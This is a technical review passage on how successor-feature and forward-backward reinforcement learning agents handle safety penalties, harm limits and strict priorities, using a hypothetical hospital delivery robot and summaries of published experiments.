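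### Unsafe states that the sample misses

Suppose, again for illustration, that 1 in 100,000 states in the training data is unsafe. The chance that 10,000 random draws include none of them is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

About 90% of samples of 10,000 labels contain no unsafe states, so the safety term adds nothing to z and the robot behaves as it would without that term. Raising the weight from 5,000 to 5 billion wouldn't help, because the weight would multiply zero. Most of the other samples contain a single unsafe state. Unsafe states then make up 1 in 10,000 labels instead of 1 in 100,000, so the penalty counts ten times too much. The average over many samples would be right, but the robot gets only one. A sample would need about 300,000 labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one unsafe state.

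This is partly fixable. Labels are easy to get if a program computes them, and a user who knows which states are unsafe can add them by hand, much as Touati and colleagues did with the goals in the maze. But B has to be accurate at those states, and B learned from the same data. Most of the agents in the 2023 tests trained on 5 million transitions. If 1 in 100,000 states were unsafe, that data would include about 50 of them, and about 1% of training batches of 1,024 would contain one. If the exploration program never hit anyone, B's output at a collision is unreliable. Touati and colleagues acknowledge that such agents can't handle tasks too different from the behaviour in their data, and a hospital would presumably try to keep collisions out of its data.

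The result also depends on which collisions the sample includes. In the two-entry example, suppose one of the ten collisions took place in a doorway where B is (1.1, −0.89) instead of (1, −1). The rescaled z becomes about (−1.008, 0.991). The user asked for east-wing deliveries, but this vector is further towards the west-wing side than the one for west-wing deliveries, because the slightly unusual collision is multiplied by 5,000 and outweighs all hundred deliveries.

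Ollivier points out a partial remedy that successor-feature agents already use. If the agent fits the weights by regression instead of taking a plain average, z no longer depends on how often each kind of state appears in the sample. This holds only if the reward is an exact weighted sum of the features, and when d is small, a penalty for one rare kind of state seldom is such a sum.

### A blurred boundary

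Ollivier explains that when the reward isn't a weighted sum of features, a perfectly trained forward-backward agent follows the best policy for the weighted sum that fits the reward most closely. If a safety rule changes the reward abruptly, even the closest fit can be strange.

Suppose a corridor loops around the hospital and has 100 positions, with an open stairwell at one of them. The user's safety reward is −5,000 at the stairwell and 0 everywhere else. The agent has 49 features: a constant and 24 pairs of sine and cosine waves around the loop. Most of the 2023 tests used 50 features, and Touati and colleagues note that forward-backward methods tend in theory to learn waves like these. The least-squares fit of the reward to these features can be calculated exactly.

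| Distance from the stairwell | User's reward | Reward after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | −5,000 | −2,450 |
| 1 step | 0 | −1,591 |
| 2 steps | 0 | −50 |
| 3 steps | 0 | +529 |

The position next to the stairwell is harmless but gets about two thirds of the stairwell's penalty. Three steps away, the fit overshoots and turns the penalty into a bonus of 529 per step. A delivery is worth 1, so a robot that starts nearby will walk to a spot three steps from the stairwell and stand there. Waiting there is dangerous if its wheels sometimes slip.

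The same features work well for reaching a goal, because the fitted reward only needs its highest point in the right place. Strict priority requires harmless routes to tie on safety, so the fitted safety reward would have to be flat across all 99 harmless positions. Any variation makes some harmless routes appear safer than others, and the weight of 5,000 makes these false differences larger than any reward from the task.

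A designer can reduce the blur by giving B less information. In the Ms. Pacman experiment, Touati and Ollivier gave F the screen images but gave B only the player's position. A low-dimensional input is easier for the model to represent, and the agent can still be given any reward that depends only on position, including nonlinear ones. A hospital robot's B could receive only the robot's position and its distance to the nearest person, but then no z could represent a reward that depends on anything else, such as whether the floor is wet.

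### Small errors multiplied by 5,000

Now suppose that the sample and the features are both perfect, and that F is only slightly wrong. Routes C and D both have no harm, with 10 deliveries on C and 20 on D, so the robot should take D. If the agent overestimates the harm on D by 0.002, the error costs D

5,000 · 0.002 = 10

and the two routes tie at 10. With an error of 0.003, D scores 5 and the robot takes C. Errors in the other direction are worse. On the earlier route B, with 60 deliveries and harm of 0.01, an estimate of 0.007 gives a score of 60 − 35 = 25. That beats the 10 points for harmless route A, so the robot takes the dangerous route despite the weight.

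The user can't fix both problems by changing M. Let G be the most that a riskier policy can gain on the task, Δh the smallest difference in harm that has to count, g the smallest task difference that should still decide between equally safe policies, and e the error in estimated harm. Then M has to be above G/Δh to put safety first, and below g/e to leave the task visible. Both are possible only if

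e < g · Δh / G

With G = 50, g = 10 and a smallest difference in harm of Δh = 0.01, the error has to be below 0.002. If Δh is 0.0001, the error has to be below 0.00002. These limits are too loose, because they leave out the error's effect on the safety comparison.

These numbers are illustrative, and Touati and colleagues' scores don't measure how accurate F was. But their agents scored about a fifth lower than a conventional agent at walking, running and reaching goals, so there is little reason to expect them to predict collisions to within two in a thousand.

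### How the expected tasks shape the features

Because z has finitely many entries, many different rewards share the same z, and the agent has to treat them alike. Ollivier studies which rewards to group together. He assumes a distribution of tasks that users might later set, called a prior, and looks for the features that give the highest average performance over it. He shows that the best single policy for all the rewards that share a z is the one that is optimal for their average.

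This is reasonable for ordinary tasks but a problem for rare, severe penalties. Suppose one in every 1,000 equally likely rewards sharing a z has a penalty of 5,000 for a certain doorway, and the others have none. The average penalty is 5, so the agent will go through the doorway whenever that gains more than 5 points, even for the one user who wanted it never to go through.

The features depend on the prior. Under a white-noise prior, which Ollivier shows is implicit in the usual use of successor features, the reward at each state is random and independent of the others. A smoother prior makes neighbouring states likely to have similar rewards. For an agent that has only one feature, can reach every state and stay there, and discounts very little, Ollivier shows that the best feature under either prior is zero except at two states. The agent compares the rewards at those two states, goes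 to the better one and stays there. A stairwell anywhere else has no effect on its behaviour. Real agents have more than one feature, but Ollivier warns that features tend to become narrow in general, because training increases each feature wherever the policies that seek it already go.

Other priors favour rewards at scattered places. A task might consist of several states drawn from the training data, each with a random positive or negative weight. This could help safety because the features have to respond to rewards anywhere, but a state that makes up 1 in 100,000 of the data also comes up in only 1 in 100,000 draws. If the weights come from a standard normal distribution, Ollivier's typical choice, the first of two weights is more than 5,000 times the size of the second in only about one task in 8,000. A safety-first reward is therefore very unusual under this prior.

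Ollivier recommends mixing priors, though he says it is unclear how much this would help. He also suggests penalising variation in performance between tasks, so that the agent doesn't raise its average by doing very badly on a few. His paper contains proofs and algorithms but no test results.

A designer who knows that every user will put safety first could train only on tasks that include a heavy penalty for collisions. According to Ollivier, forward-backward features are not necessarily the best when the prior over tasks is known. Features trained for this purpose should have a sharper boundary at the stairwell and make east easier to distinguish from west. But the agent would still have trained with a particular finite weight on the collision penalty.

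### Whether better features solve the problem

Poor features might seem to explain all of this, and there is good evidence that they hurt performance. In *Successor Feature Representations*, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021) tested what happens when the reward isn't a weighted sum of the features. Their agent moves through four rooms and collects boxes and triangles, each orange or blue. The features record colour and shape separately, so no weights can make orange boxes and blue triangles good while making orange triangles and blue boxes bad.

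The proposed alternative keeps the features but drops the weighted sum. The agent learns how often it can expect each combination of feature values to occur, with later occurrences discounted, instead of learning the expected total of each feature. A user can then assign any reward to any combination, and a policy's value is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by the expected frequency of its combination.

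Each agent learned 300 tasks in a row, with 20,000 steps of practice on each, so the experiment measured how much old policies help an agent learn new tasks, not how well it performs on them immediately. When a weighted sum fitted the rewards well, with a mean error of 0.125, ordinary successor features did about as well as the alternative, but at a mean error of 1.625 they earned less than half as much. In a second environment, where a car-like agent earns rewards for keeping certain distances from three markers, successor features did worse than ordinary Q-learning, which reuses nothing from earlier tasks.

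Reinke and Alameda-Pineda also let agents learn their own features from the first few tasks. These agents scored well below the alternative with given features, even though learned features can in principle capture non-linear effects, and eight learned features did worse than four. They suggest that features learned from early tasks represent later ones poorly. A pretrained agent is in the same position when its user invents a new safety rule.

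Earlier work on successor features guarantees that the agent's shortfall from the best possible value is at most 2/(1 − γ) times a sum of errors, one of which is the largest misfit between the reward and the weighted sum that approximates it. For a safety rule, this misfit can be very large. In the stairwell example it is 2,550, so with γ = 0.9, which makes the multiplier 20, the guarantee allows a shortfall of at least 51,000 in a building where no task is worth more than 10. This figure is an upper limit, not a prediction, but it is too loose to give the user any assurance.

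Mertens and colleagues describe the limiting case of better features, which is one feature per state. Every reward that depends on the state is then a weighted sum of the features, because w can list the reward of each state. With 100 features instead of 49, the stairwell gets −5,000 and its neighbours get exactly 0. This removes the blur, but the number of features rises quickly with the size of the environment. A building with 1,000 positions and 20 doors that can each be open or shut has over a billion states, and would need a feature for each.

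An easier fix works for rules that apply to a single moment. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car collision. The risk of injury rises faster than the force of the impact, so many light bumps don't add up to the risk of one heavy crash. A designer can compute this risk at each step and add it as another feature with a weight of 1, so that the agent adds up risks instead of forces.

An extra feature generally cannot express a non-linear rule about totals, because once the agent has added up each feature over time, it can only combine the totals by a weighted sum. An added feature could cancel the reward for a delivery that happens in the same step as a collision, but not for one that happened an hour earlier. Strict priority is a rule about totals, so even with perfect features the user has to choose an M.

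### Toxic exposure by the day and by the month

Mertens and colleagues built a small scheduling problem to show how much this difference matters. Three employees with different skills share three tasks of different toxicity for 30 days. An employee's daily dose is the toxicity of the task times one minus the employee's skill, plus some noise. Without the noise, the doses are:

| Employee (skill) | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
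|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 (0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 (0.20) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

One rule applies to the daily dose, with utility falling sharply around 25. Another applies to the monthly total, with utility falling around 400. Suppose employee 1 always does task 1, employee 2 does task 2, and employee 3 does task 3. Their daily doses are 17.5, 10 and 8, all below 25. After 30 days their totals are 525, 300 and 240, so employee 1 is well above 400. If employee 2 takes over task 1 on some days to relieve employee 1, employee 2's dose on those days is 28, which is above the daily level of 25.

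The learned schedules reflect this conflict. The agent trained on the daily rule, the only one that successor features can express, mostly kept people on the tasks that matched their skills. (The paper calls this policy averse to switching in one place and a switching policy in another.) The agent trained on each month's total moved people around, kept everyone's total near 400 and sometimes exceeded the daily level. A third agent applied the monthly rule to the average over many months. It rotated employees 1 and 2 and sacrificed employee 3, who had the least experience. A fourth, trained on all the rules at once, usually gave employee 3 the most toxic task.

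Mertens and colleagues conclude that the company needs more staff or better protection, and that someone looking at one timescale could miss this. The experiment used only three random seeds, and each rule had its own learning algorithm, so some of the differences between rules may come from the algorithms. The experiment also doesn't test strict priority. Every rule adds or multiplies the utilities of the three employees, which is why an agent could trade one person's health for that of the other two.

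A single reward can still express some rules about totals. If the state includes each employee's running total, a rule about one month's total becomes a rule about the state on the last day. Mertens and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that such constructions work for rules that apply to individual runs. But a pretrained agent would need the running total in its state from the start of pretraining. No state contains expected harm, which is an average over possible runs, most of which never happen.

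### Features that depend on the reward

Another way to improve the features is to let them depend on the reward. In all the agents so far, z is a linear function of the reward. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier proposed auto-regressive features in 2024 to remove this restriction. Ollivier describes the idea as computing z in stages:

z₁ = average of r(s) · φ₁(s)

z₂ = average of r(s) · φ₂(s, z₁)

The first stage gives a rough description of the reward. The second uses features that depend on the first stage's result, and later stages can do the same. For the robot, z₁ might show that the penalties are somewhere in the north corridor, and φ₂ could then divide that corridor finely and ignore the rest of the building. With fixed features, the agent would need fine detail everywhere. According to Ollivier, two stages are enough, in theory, to remove the limit that linearity puts on the mapping from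 rewards to z.

This could sharpen the boundary around the stairwell. It doesn't help with unsafe states missing from the sample, because both stages average over labelled states and a missing state adds zero to each average. Linear encoding would also let a hospital compute a safety vector once, multiply it by 5,000 and add it to the vector for each new task. Two-stage encoding doesn't allow this, because φ₂ changes when the task changes z₁, so the agent has to encode the combined reward from scratch for each task.

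The input r(s) is still a single number for each state, so someone has to combine harm and deliveries into that number before the first stage begins. The encoding has no separate place for a reward that should only break ties.

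## Successor-feature agents with a limit on harm

A hospital may find it easier to state how many collisions it would tolerate than to choose between safety weights of 500 and 5,000. With a harm limit, the hospital supplies that number and an algorithm searches for the weight. This method suits successor-feature agents, which predict collisions and deliveries separately and can score a stored policy under a new weight with one multiplication.

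### From a limit to a weight

Let L be the most harm the user will accept. The usual method subtracts a penalty for exceeding L from the task value:

deliveries − λ · (harm − L)

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm starts with some λ, often 0, and repeats two steps. The agent finds the policy with the highest score, and the algorithm then compares that policy's harm with the limit and updates λ:

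new λ = max(0, λ + η · (harm − L))

Here η is a step size. λ rises while the harm exceeds the limit and falls while the harm is below it, though never below zero. λ stops changing once the harm equals the limit, or at zero if the robot stays within the limit without any penalty.

The term λ · L is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. The robot therefore maximises deliveries minus λ times harm, which is the earlier weighted score with λ in place of M. For an agent with one safety feature and one delivery feature, the search ends with the weight vector w = (λ, 1).

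The robot that chooses its own speed makes 10√h extra deliveries at harm h, and under a weight of λ it settles on h = 25/λ². Its harm equals the limit L when λ = 5/√L, so a limit of 0.0001 requires a λ of 500. Suppose the algorithm starts at λ = 100, where the harm is 0.0025. With η = 100,000, λ rises to 340 in the first round but then takes about 60 rounds to reach 490, and the robot exceeds its limit throughout. With η = 1,000,000, λ jumps to 2,500 and takes more than 20 rounds to come back down near 500, during which the robot gives up deliveries that the limit allows.

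Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attribute broken limits during training to this kind of overshoot and oscillation. Their update also responds to the current size of the excess and how fast it is changing, which damps the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller for the same purpose. The swings are dangerous if the robot has to drive around the hospital to find out how much harm each λ causes, but an agent with accurate successor features can do most of the search by calculation.

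In principle, searching for a weight loses nothing. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that at the right λ, the highest score equals the best task value obtainable within the limit. The proof requires bounded rewards and a policy that meets the limit with room to spare. They also point out that limits and weights give the same frontier of best trade-offs, although a limit is often much simpler to specify.

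### Limits close to zero

A harm limit L approaches a strict priority as L approaches the lowest harm any policy can achieve, which is zero for the robot that chooses its speed.

| Harm limit | Multiplier | Extra deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 500 | 0.1 |
| 0.000001 | 5,000 | 0.01 |
| 0 | No finite value | 0 |

The multiplier λ is the number of extra deliveries gained per unit of extra harm allowed. Suppose a policy's harm is below the limit by s, and no permitted policy makes more than G deliveries beyond what it makes. At the right λ, this policy's score is its deliveries plus λ · s, which can't exceed the deliveries of the best permitted policy. So λ · s is at most G, and λ is at most G/s. When the limit equals the lowest possible harm, s is zero and the bound disappears.

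The algorithm works better in a finite building, where it automates the search for M, provided that its estimates of harm are accurate enough for such a large weight. If the safest policy causes no harm and the user sets L to zero, the algorithm raises λ until the harm is zero, and the final λ is a large enough safety weight. If even the safest policy causes some harm, no policy meets the limit and λ rises forever, but the robot still settles on the safest policy once λ is high enough (above 40 for the choice between Careful and Express).

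Some designers use the multiplier as a warning signal. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a motion planner for self-driving cars learns a multiplier for each state. Zero means the state is safe, a finite value means it is on the boundary, and an infinite value means no policy can meet the constraint. In practice, the planner treats any value above a threshold as infinite. This would give a false warning for the robot that chooses its speed, because a limit of zero drives λ past any threshold even though the robot can meet the limit by crawling.

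Some evidence suggests that very strict limits also cause trouble in practice. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) compares its method with Lagrangian ones on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Earlier work on these tasks had allowed a cost of 25 per run. With a limit of 0, the Lagrangian methods could not earn a reasonable reward, which the paper attributes to unstable training.

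### Reusing stored policies under a limit

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, combine the multiplier with a library of stored policies. A new task consists of two weight vectors, one for the reward and one for safety. Multiplying a stored policy's successor features by each of these gives its task value Q_r and its safety value Q_c, where a higher Q_c is safer. In each state, the agent takes the action for which

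Q_r + λ · Q_c

is highest under any stored policy.

Finding the best λ by training on the new task would defeat the purpose of reusing policies, so Feng and colleagues estimate it from the library. The algorithm starts at λ = 0, picks the stored policy with the highest score, adjusts λ according to how far that policy is from the limit, and repeats with ever smaller steps. (The printed update compares the limit with the task value, but the argument only works with the safety value.)

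Suppose an agent has three policies in its library, Careful, Steady and Express, and a limit of 0.07 collisions. At λ = 0, Express scores highest but exceeds the limit by 0.05, so λ rises. Above λ = 40, Careful scores highest and is 0.05 under the limit, so λ falls. λ converges to 40, where the two policies tie, although meeting the limit exactly would require a random mixture of both. The best λ depends on the state, so the agent re-estimates it periodically as it moves. Each estimate applies the limit to harm from that state onwards, regardless of what has already happened that day.

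Feng and colleagues prove a bound on how far the agent's combined score can fall short of the best possible one. Apart from a smaller term that also depends on the multipliers, it is 2/(1 − γ) times the sum of four quantities, calculated for whichever stored task makes the bound smallest:

- the difference between the reward weights of the new task and the stored one;
- the difference between their safety weights, after multiplying each by its own best λ;
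- the error in the estimate of λ;
- the error in the stored values, multiplied by 1 + λ.

The last two quantities make the bound very loose for strict limits. With γ = 0.9, the factor in front is 20. If the stored values are wrong by 0.001, the last quantity adds about 10 to the bound at λ = 500 and about 100 at λ = 5,000, in a building where no task is worth more than 10. A 1% error in a λ of 500 adds another 100. If the two tasks have the same safety rule but require different multipliers for it, the second quantity is still positive. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within the limit, because it applies to the combined score, where extra deliveries can make up for extra harm.

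The largest experiment used a grid of four rooms containing 18 objects, a goal and some traps. Objects were worth between −1 and 1, with new values for each of 128 tasks. The goal was worth 2 and each trap was worth −0.1. The limit on expected discounted trap visits was 0.00005, close to zero. The other two environments were a robot arm with two joints and a wheeled robot that could press a valuable button inside a trap. Feng and colleagues' agent generally had the fewest failures of the three methods that reused policies. Two methods that started from scratch on each task did not converge in the steps allowed.

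The agent practised each task for 20,000 steps in the four rooms, and 12% of those moves were random. When the researchers turned off the random moves after the 64th task, failures almost stopped, so most of the remaining failures had come from exploration and not from a poorly chosen λ.

The estimated λ also led to fewer failures than fixed values of 0 and 1. But a fixed λ of 1 is a weak baseline. At that weight, a trap lowers the reward by 0.1 while an object can add 1, so the agent gains reward by walking through a trap to reach a good object. The experiment shows that estimating λ is better than setting it too low, but not that it is better than a fixed weight of 100 or 1,000, which a user with a strict priority would try first.

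### SafeDSR

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) describes SafeDSR, an agent that learns one set of successor features, without a library, and adjusts λ while it trains. One network turns each state and action into 128 features. One set of weights predicts the reward from these features, and another predicts the cost. A second network predicts the successor features, and multiplying them by the two sets of weights gives the expected future reward Q and the expected future cost K. The agent takes the action with the highest Q − λ · (K − b), where b is the cost budget. Since b is the same for every action, the agent again follows a single weight vector, the reward weights minus λ times the cost weights.

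The researchers built a second agent, SafeDQN, to test whether this separation helps. It has a single network trained on the reward minus λ times the cost, so every change in λ makes its learned values out of date. In SafeDSR, a new λ affects the next action immediately, but the successor features still describe the policy the agent followed under the old λ and take time to update.

Both agents had to find a goal in a simulated maze of one, two or three rooms. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and each step reduced the reward by 0.01. Each step in a marked area added 1 to a separate harm score, which had a limit of 5 per run. Girstl and colleagues also tested eleven existing algorithms. They trained each agent ten times, for 500,000 steps, and counted the runs that reached the goal without exceeding the limit. The figures are averages over the middle half of the ten repetitions.

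| Algorithm | One room | Two rooms | Three rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDSR | 3,791.7 | 2,137.5 | 681.8 |
| SafeDQN | 8,163.5 | 97.5 | 0.2 |
| Best of the eleven others | 6,898.5 | 9.0 | 0.0 |

SafeDSR led by a huge margin in the larger mazes, but the researchers had tuned it and ran the eleven existing algorithms on default settings. They also suspect that exploration explains much of the gap, because a quarter of SafeDSR's moves stayed random to the end, while many of the other agents got stuck in corners. SafeDQN explored just as much, so it is the fairer comparison, and it did much better in two rooms when trained for longer. In three rooms, SafeDSR ended with an average cost of 5.8, above its budget of 5. The plain average over all ten repetitions was 26.0, because some of them went badly wrong.

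### The same limit on a different task

A new task can need a new multiplier even when the limit and the building stay the same. Suppose the next batch of parcels is worth twice as much, so the robot that chooses its speed now gains 20√h. With the old λ of 500, it chooses h = 0.0004, which is four times the limit of 0.0001. It needs a λ of 1,000 to meet the limit again. If the parcels are instead worth half as much, the old λ keeps the harm at a quarter of the limit, and the robot makes fewer deliveries than the limit allows.

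The usable range varies across environments. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in each of five simulated environments to find the largest at which agents kept more than 75% of the return they earned with no penalty. It was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. Two of the environments are versions of the same goal-reaching problem, but the value was 30 for a simple point-shaped robot and 10 for a car.

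Girstl and colleagues changed the safety rule instead of the task. They trained SafeDSR with costs in a diamond-shaped area, then moved the costs to a square or swapped the allowed and forbidden areas. Retraining only the reward and cost weights generally improved the agent's routes, and even after the swap it eventually found a permitted path to the goal. They then adjusted λ in a separate phase, because a new layout generally changes how strong the penalty has to be. The agent had also learned little about places it had previously avoided, and showing the feature network random positions from the whole maze beforehand helped.

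For a pretrained agent, these results favour storing the limit and recalculating λ whenever the task or the safety rule changes. The calculation takes little compute, but its result is only as accurate as the agent's predictions of harm, including those for places the agent has rarely visited.

### A safety controller outside the weights

Spacecraft engineers often handle the most serious risks outside the weights. In Cannon, Gresavage and colleagues' *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a small spacecraft flies around a satellite and inspects 100 points on its surface. Five weights cover points inspected, crashes, time, fuel and interventions by a separate safety controller. The controller checks each action and changes any that could lead to a crash or excessive speed, but only as much as necessary. The task weights can make the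 agent more or less likely to approach the satellite, but they can't switch off the controller.

The agent is called "stacked" because it has a separate network for each successor feature. With the controller on, it used 10.88 units of fuel on average, against 191.82 for a conventional agent, though both figures varied widely between runs. With the controller off, the two designs used similar amounts. The stacked agent's networks had 26 times as many parameters, so size may account for part of the difference. Cannon and colleagues mainly measured fuel use, and the safety came from the controller.

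This arrangement gives some rules real priority over the task, but those rules must be known in advance. Engineers can specify how a spacecraft moves and what distance is too close. In a hospital corridor where every route carries some risk of a collision, a controller that only blocks unsafe actions would have to block every action or accept some level of risk, and someone would have to choose that level.

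## Soft forward-backward agents and rules that need randomised behaviour

Sometimes the best policy under a harm limit is one that no weight vector makes uniquely optimal. Suppose the robot shuttles along one corridor and decides before each trip whether to drive slowly or fast. A slow trip delivers one parcel and harms nobody, while a fast trip delivers two and adds 0.01 to expected harm. With γ = 0.9 and an endless series of trips, always driving slowly gives 10 deliveries and no harm, and always driving fast gives 20 deliveries and harm of 0.1. If the limit is 0.05, the robot does best by choosing each trip's speed with a fair coin toss, which gives 15 deliveries and harm of 0.05.

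A search for the multiplier ends at λ = 100, where slow driving, fast driving and every mixture of them all score 10. The robot can therefore maximise the weighted score without tossing the coin. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays at random, but the opponent could exploit any strategy except random play.

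The post also gives an example in which the right mixture depends on where the agent starts. In the left of two states, the agent can stay and get zero under both rewards, or move right for a task reward of 1 and a second reward of −1. An agent that starts in the right state gets 1 under both rewards. Only the first step counts, and the expected second reward must not be negative. The agent must therefore stay in the left state with a probability of at least 0.75 if it starts there 80% of the time, but only at least one third if it starts there 60% of the time.

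The amount of randomness can be small. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the best policy under L limits has to randomise in at most L states. If the state also recorded the robot's last trip, the robot could avoid randomness entirely by alternating slow and fast trips, starting with a slow one, for 14.7 deliveries and harm of 0.047. A hospital might prefer this alternating policy, since people find it hard to hold a machine accountable for a random choice.

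Under strict priority, the robot must drive slowly on every trip. In a finite environment with discounting, some deterministic policy is always best under this rule, so the robot does not need to randomise.

### Why the standard agent doesn't toss coins

Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) prove in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* that a forward-backward agent can satisfy all its training conditions without learning any randomised policy. Their counterexample has one state and two actions, like the corridor. If B gives each action its own entry, z is the pair of rewards for a slow and a fast trip, and F lists the expected discounted number of trips of each kind.

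Under the policy that always drives fast, a robot that starts with a fast trip makes 10 discounted fast trips. If it starts with a slow one, it makes 1 slow trip and 9 fast ones. The two actions have values of

fast: 10 · z_fast

slow: z_slow + 9 · z_fast

Fast driving has the higher value exactly when z_fast is above z_slow, and vice versa, so the agent can always follow the larger entry of z and be optimal for its reward. If the two entries are equal, a coin toss would also be optimal, but the training conditions don't require it.

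This agent fails at any task that rewards variety. Bagatella and colleagues use entropy, a measure of randomness that is 0 when one action is certain and ln 2, or about 0.69, when two are equally likely. Every policy the agent has learned has an entropy of 0. The researchers also trained a standard agent in a small environment, and all the policies it returned were nearly deterministic.

### Adding randomness to training

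Their remedy, soft forward-backward representations, adds entropy to the reward during training. An action's value becomes

F(s,a,z) · z + expected discounted entropy of the policy

and the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to e raised to that value. A better action is more likely, but every action keeps some probability. In the corridor, the future is the same whichever speed the robot picks, so only the difference between the two rewards matters. With a safety weight of λ, a fast trip is worth 2 − 0.01λ and a slow one 1. The best soft policies are:

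| Safety weight λ | Chance of a fast trip | Deliveries | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 17.3 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 50% | 15 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 1.8% | 10.2 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 0.012% | 10.001 | 0.000012 |

A standard agent would jump from always fast to always slow at λ = 100. The soft agent passes through every mixture of the two, so it can meet a limit of 0.05, or a limit of 0.03 at a weight of about 185.

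The scale of the reward now matters too, because multiplying both rewards by 10 makes entropy less important and the policy less random. Touati and colleagues rescaled every z to the same length, which would discard the scale. Bagatella and colleagues instead divide z by its length plus one, so its new length is between 0 and 1. At length 0 the policy picks actions uniformly at random, and it becomes deterministic as the length approaches 1. One figure caption in their paper has this the wrong way round. They train on vectors of all these lengths.

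Tests on a simulated two-legged walker confirm that a longer z makes the agent's actions less random. As the length of z rose from 0 to 1, the entropy of the actions fell steadily and the average return on ordinary tasks rose from 123 to 702. At low randomness, the soft agents did at least as well as the standard ones on ordinary tasks, so the extra policies did little harm to performance there.

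### Searching 1,024 policies

When the objective isn't a plain reward, the agent usually has no formula for z, the vector that selects its policy. Bagatella and colleagues draw 1,024 vectors at random, predict which states each vector's policy would visit, compute the objective from those predictions, and keep the vector with the best result. The search requires no further training or interaction with the environment.

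Two models can predict the visits. The implicit model reuses the agent's own maps: it weights each recorded state by the product of F and B, then samples states according to those weights. The explicit model is an extra network that learns during pretraining to generate the states a policy will visit. It takes more compute to train but was much more accurate in the small environment tested.

In that environment, the agent starts at the centre of a plane, picks a point, jumps there and stays. The constrained task is to maximise the discounted share of time spent near a goal while keeping that share below 0.9. A deterministic policy spends either all its time near the goal, which breaks the limit, or none. The best policy picks the goal slightly less than 90% of the time. Scores run from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well the predicted ranking of policies matched the real one, where 1 is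 a perfect match.

| Agent | Model of visits | Score on the constrained task | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Implicit | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Standard | Explicit | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Soft | Implicit | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Soft | Explicit | 0.65 ± 0.52 | 0.96 |

So random policies weren't enough without accurate predictions. The last score, 0.65, is an average over only three training runs, with a 95% interval that assumes normally distributed scores. Since no score can exceed 1, an interval this wide around that average means that two runs scored high and one scored close to zero. The usual correction for three runs would more than double the width, and the interval would then include zero. The result is good evidence that the method can find a suitable mixture, because no deterministic policy could have produced the high scores. It gives very little evidence of how often the method succeeds.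 There is firmer evidence that the soft agent's behaviour is more varied in general. When the task was to visit as many places as possible, the soft agent scored 0.90 and the standard agent scored 0.37, both with the explicit model.

The task also caps the quantity the agent is trying to maximise, rather than a separate harm. So it tests whether the agent can randomise, not whether it can trade deliveries against collisions.

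Bagatella and colleagues tried a different constrained task on four larger simulations. The agent had to move quickly in one direction but also spend some of its time moving backwards. The table gives average speeds over five runs, with explicit models for the standard and soft agents. The first column shows a baseline that picks one of the standard agent's policies at random.

| Simulation | Random choice | Standard | Soft |
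|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.13 ± 0.22 | 0.23 ± 0.32 | 0.17 ± 0.19 |
| Cheetah | 0.11 ± 0.08 | 0.14 ± 0.18 | 0.23 ± 0.07 |
| Quadruped | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Maze | −0.01 ± 0.11 | 0.53 ± 0.24 | 0.57 ± 0.14 |

The intervals for the standard and soft agents overlap in all four simulations, and the soft agent is clearly better than a random choice only in the maze. The overlap isn't very surprising, since a deterministic policy can meet the limit by moving backwards briefly. Bagatella and colleagues say that deterministic policies may be enough for some of these objectives. The soft agent had a large advantage on tasks where randomness was the point, such as imitating an expert whose actions contained random noise.

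### Whether the theorem covers strict priorities

Bagatella and colleagues prove that for any differentiable function of a policy's visit counts, some z gives a result as close to the best possible as you like. The proof has three steps:

- Any policy that gives every action some probability is the best soft policy for some reward, namely the logarithm of its own action probabilities. An exact soft agent has therefore learned it.
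- Take the best policy for the objective and replace a small fraction α of its choices with uniformly random ones. Every action now has some probability, so the agent has learned this policy too.
- The visit counts of the two policies differ by at most 2α/(1 − γ), so a small enough α makes the difference in the objective as small as required.

The last step needs only continuity, which differentiability guarantees. The theorem also assumes exact maps, which generally require z to have as many entries as there are state-action pairs. It shows only that a good z exists, not that 1,024 random draws will include it.

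The theorem applies to a harm limit if the limit is replaced with a smooth penalty. In the corridor, the user could subtract K times the square of the amount by which harm exceeds 0.05. This penalty is differentiable everywhere, and the best policy for it exceeds the limit by 50/K, or 0.001 when K is 50,000. Starting the penalty slightly below 0.05 would keep harm within the limit.

Strict priority doesn't fit, because no real-valued function represents it. The paper doesn't discuss this case, but its first step shows the problem. Every soft policy with z shorter than 1 sometimes drives fast, so it does more harm than always driving slowly. A policy with probability α of a fast trip has a harm of 0.1α, so a policy with half that probability ranks above it. The soft agent therefore has no best policy under strict priority, because another soft policy always ranks higher.

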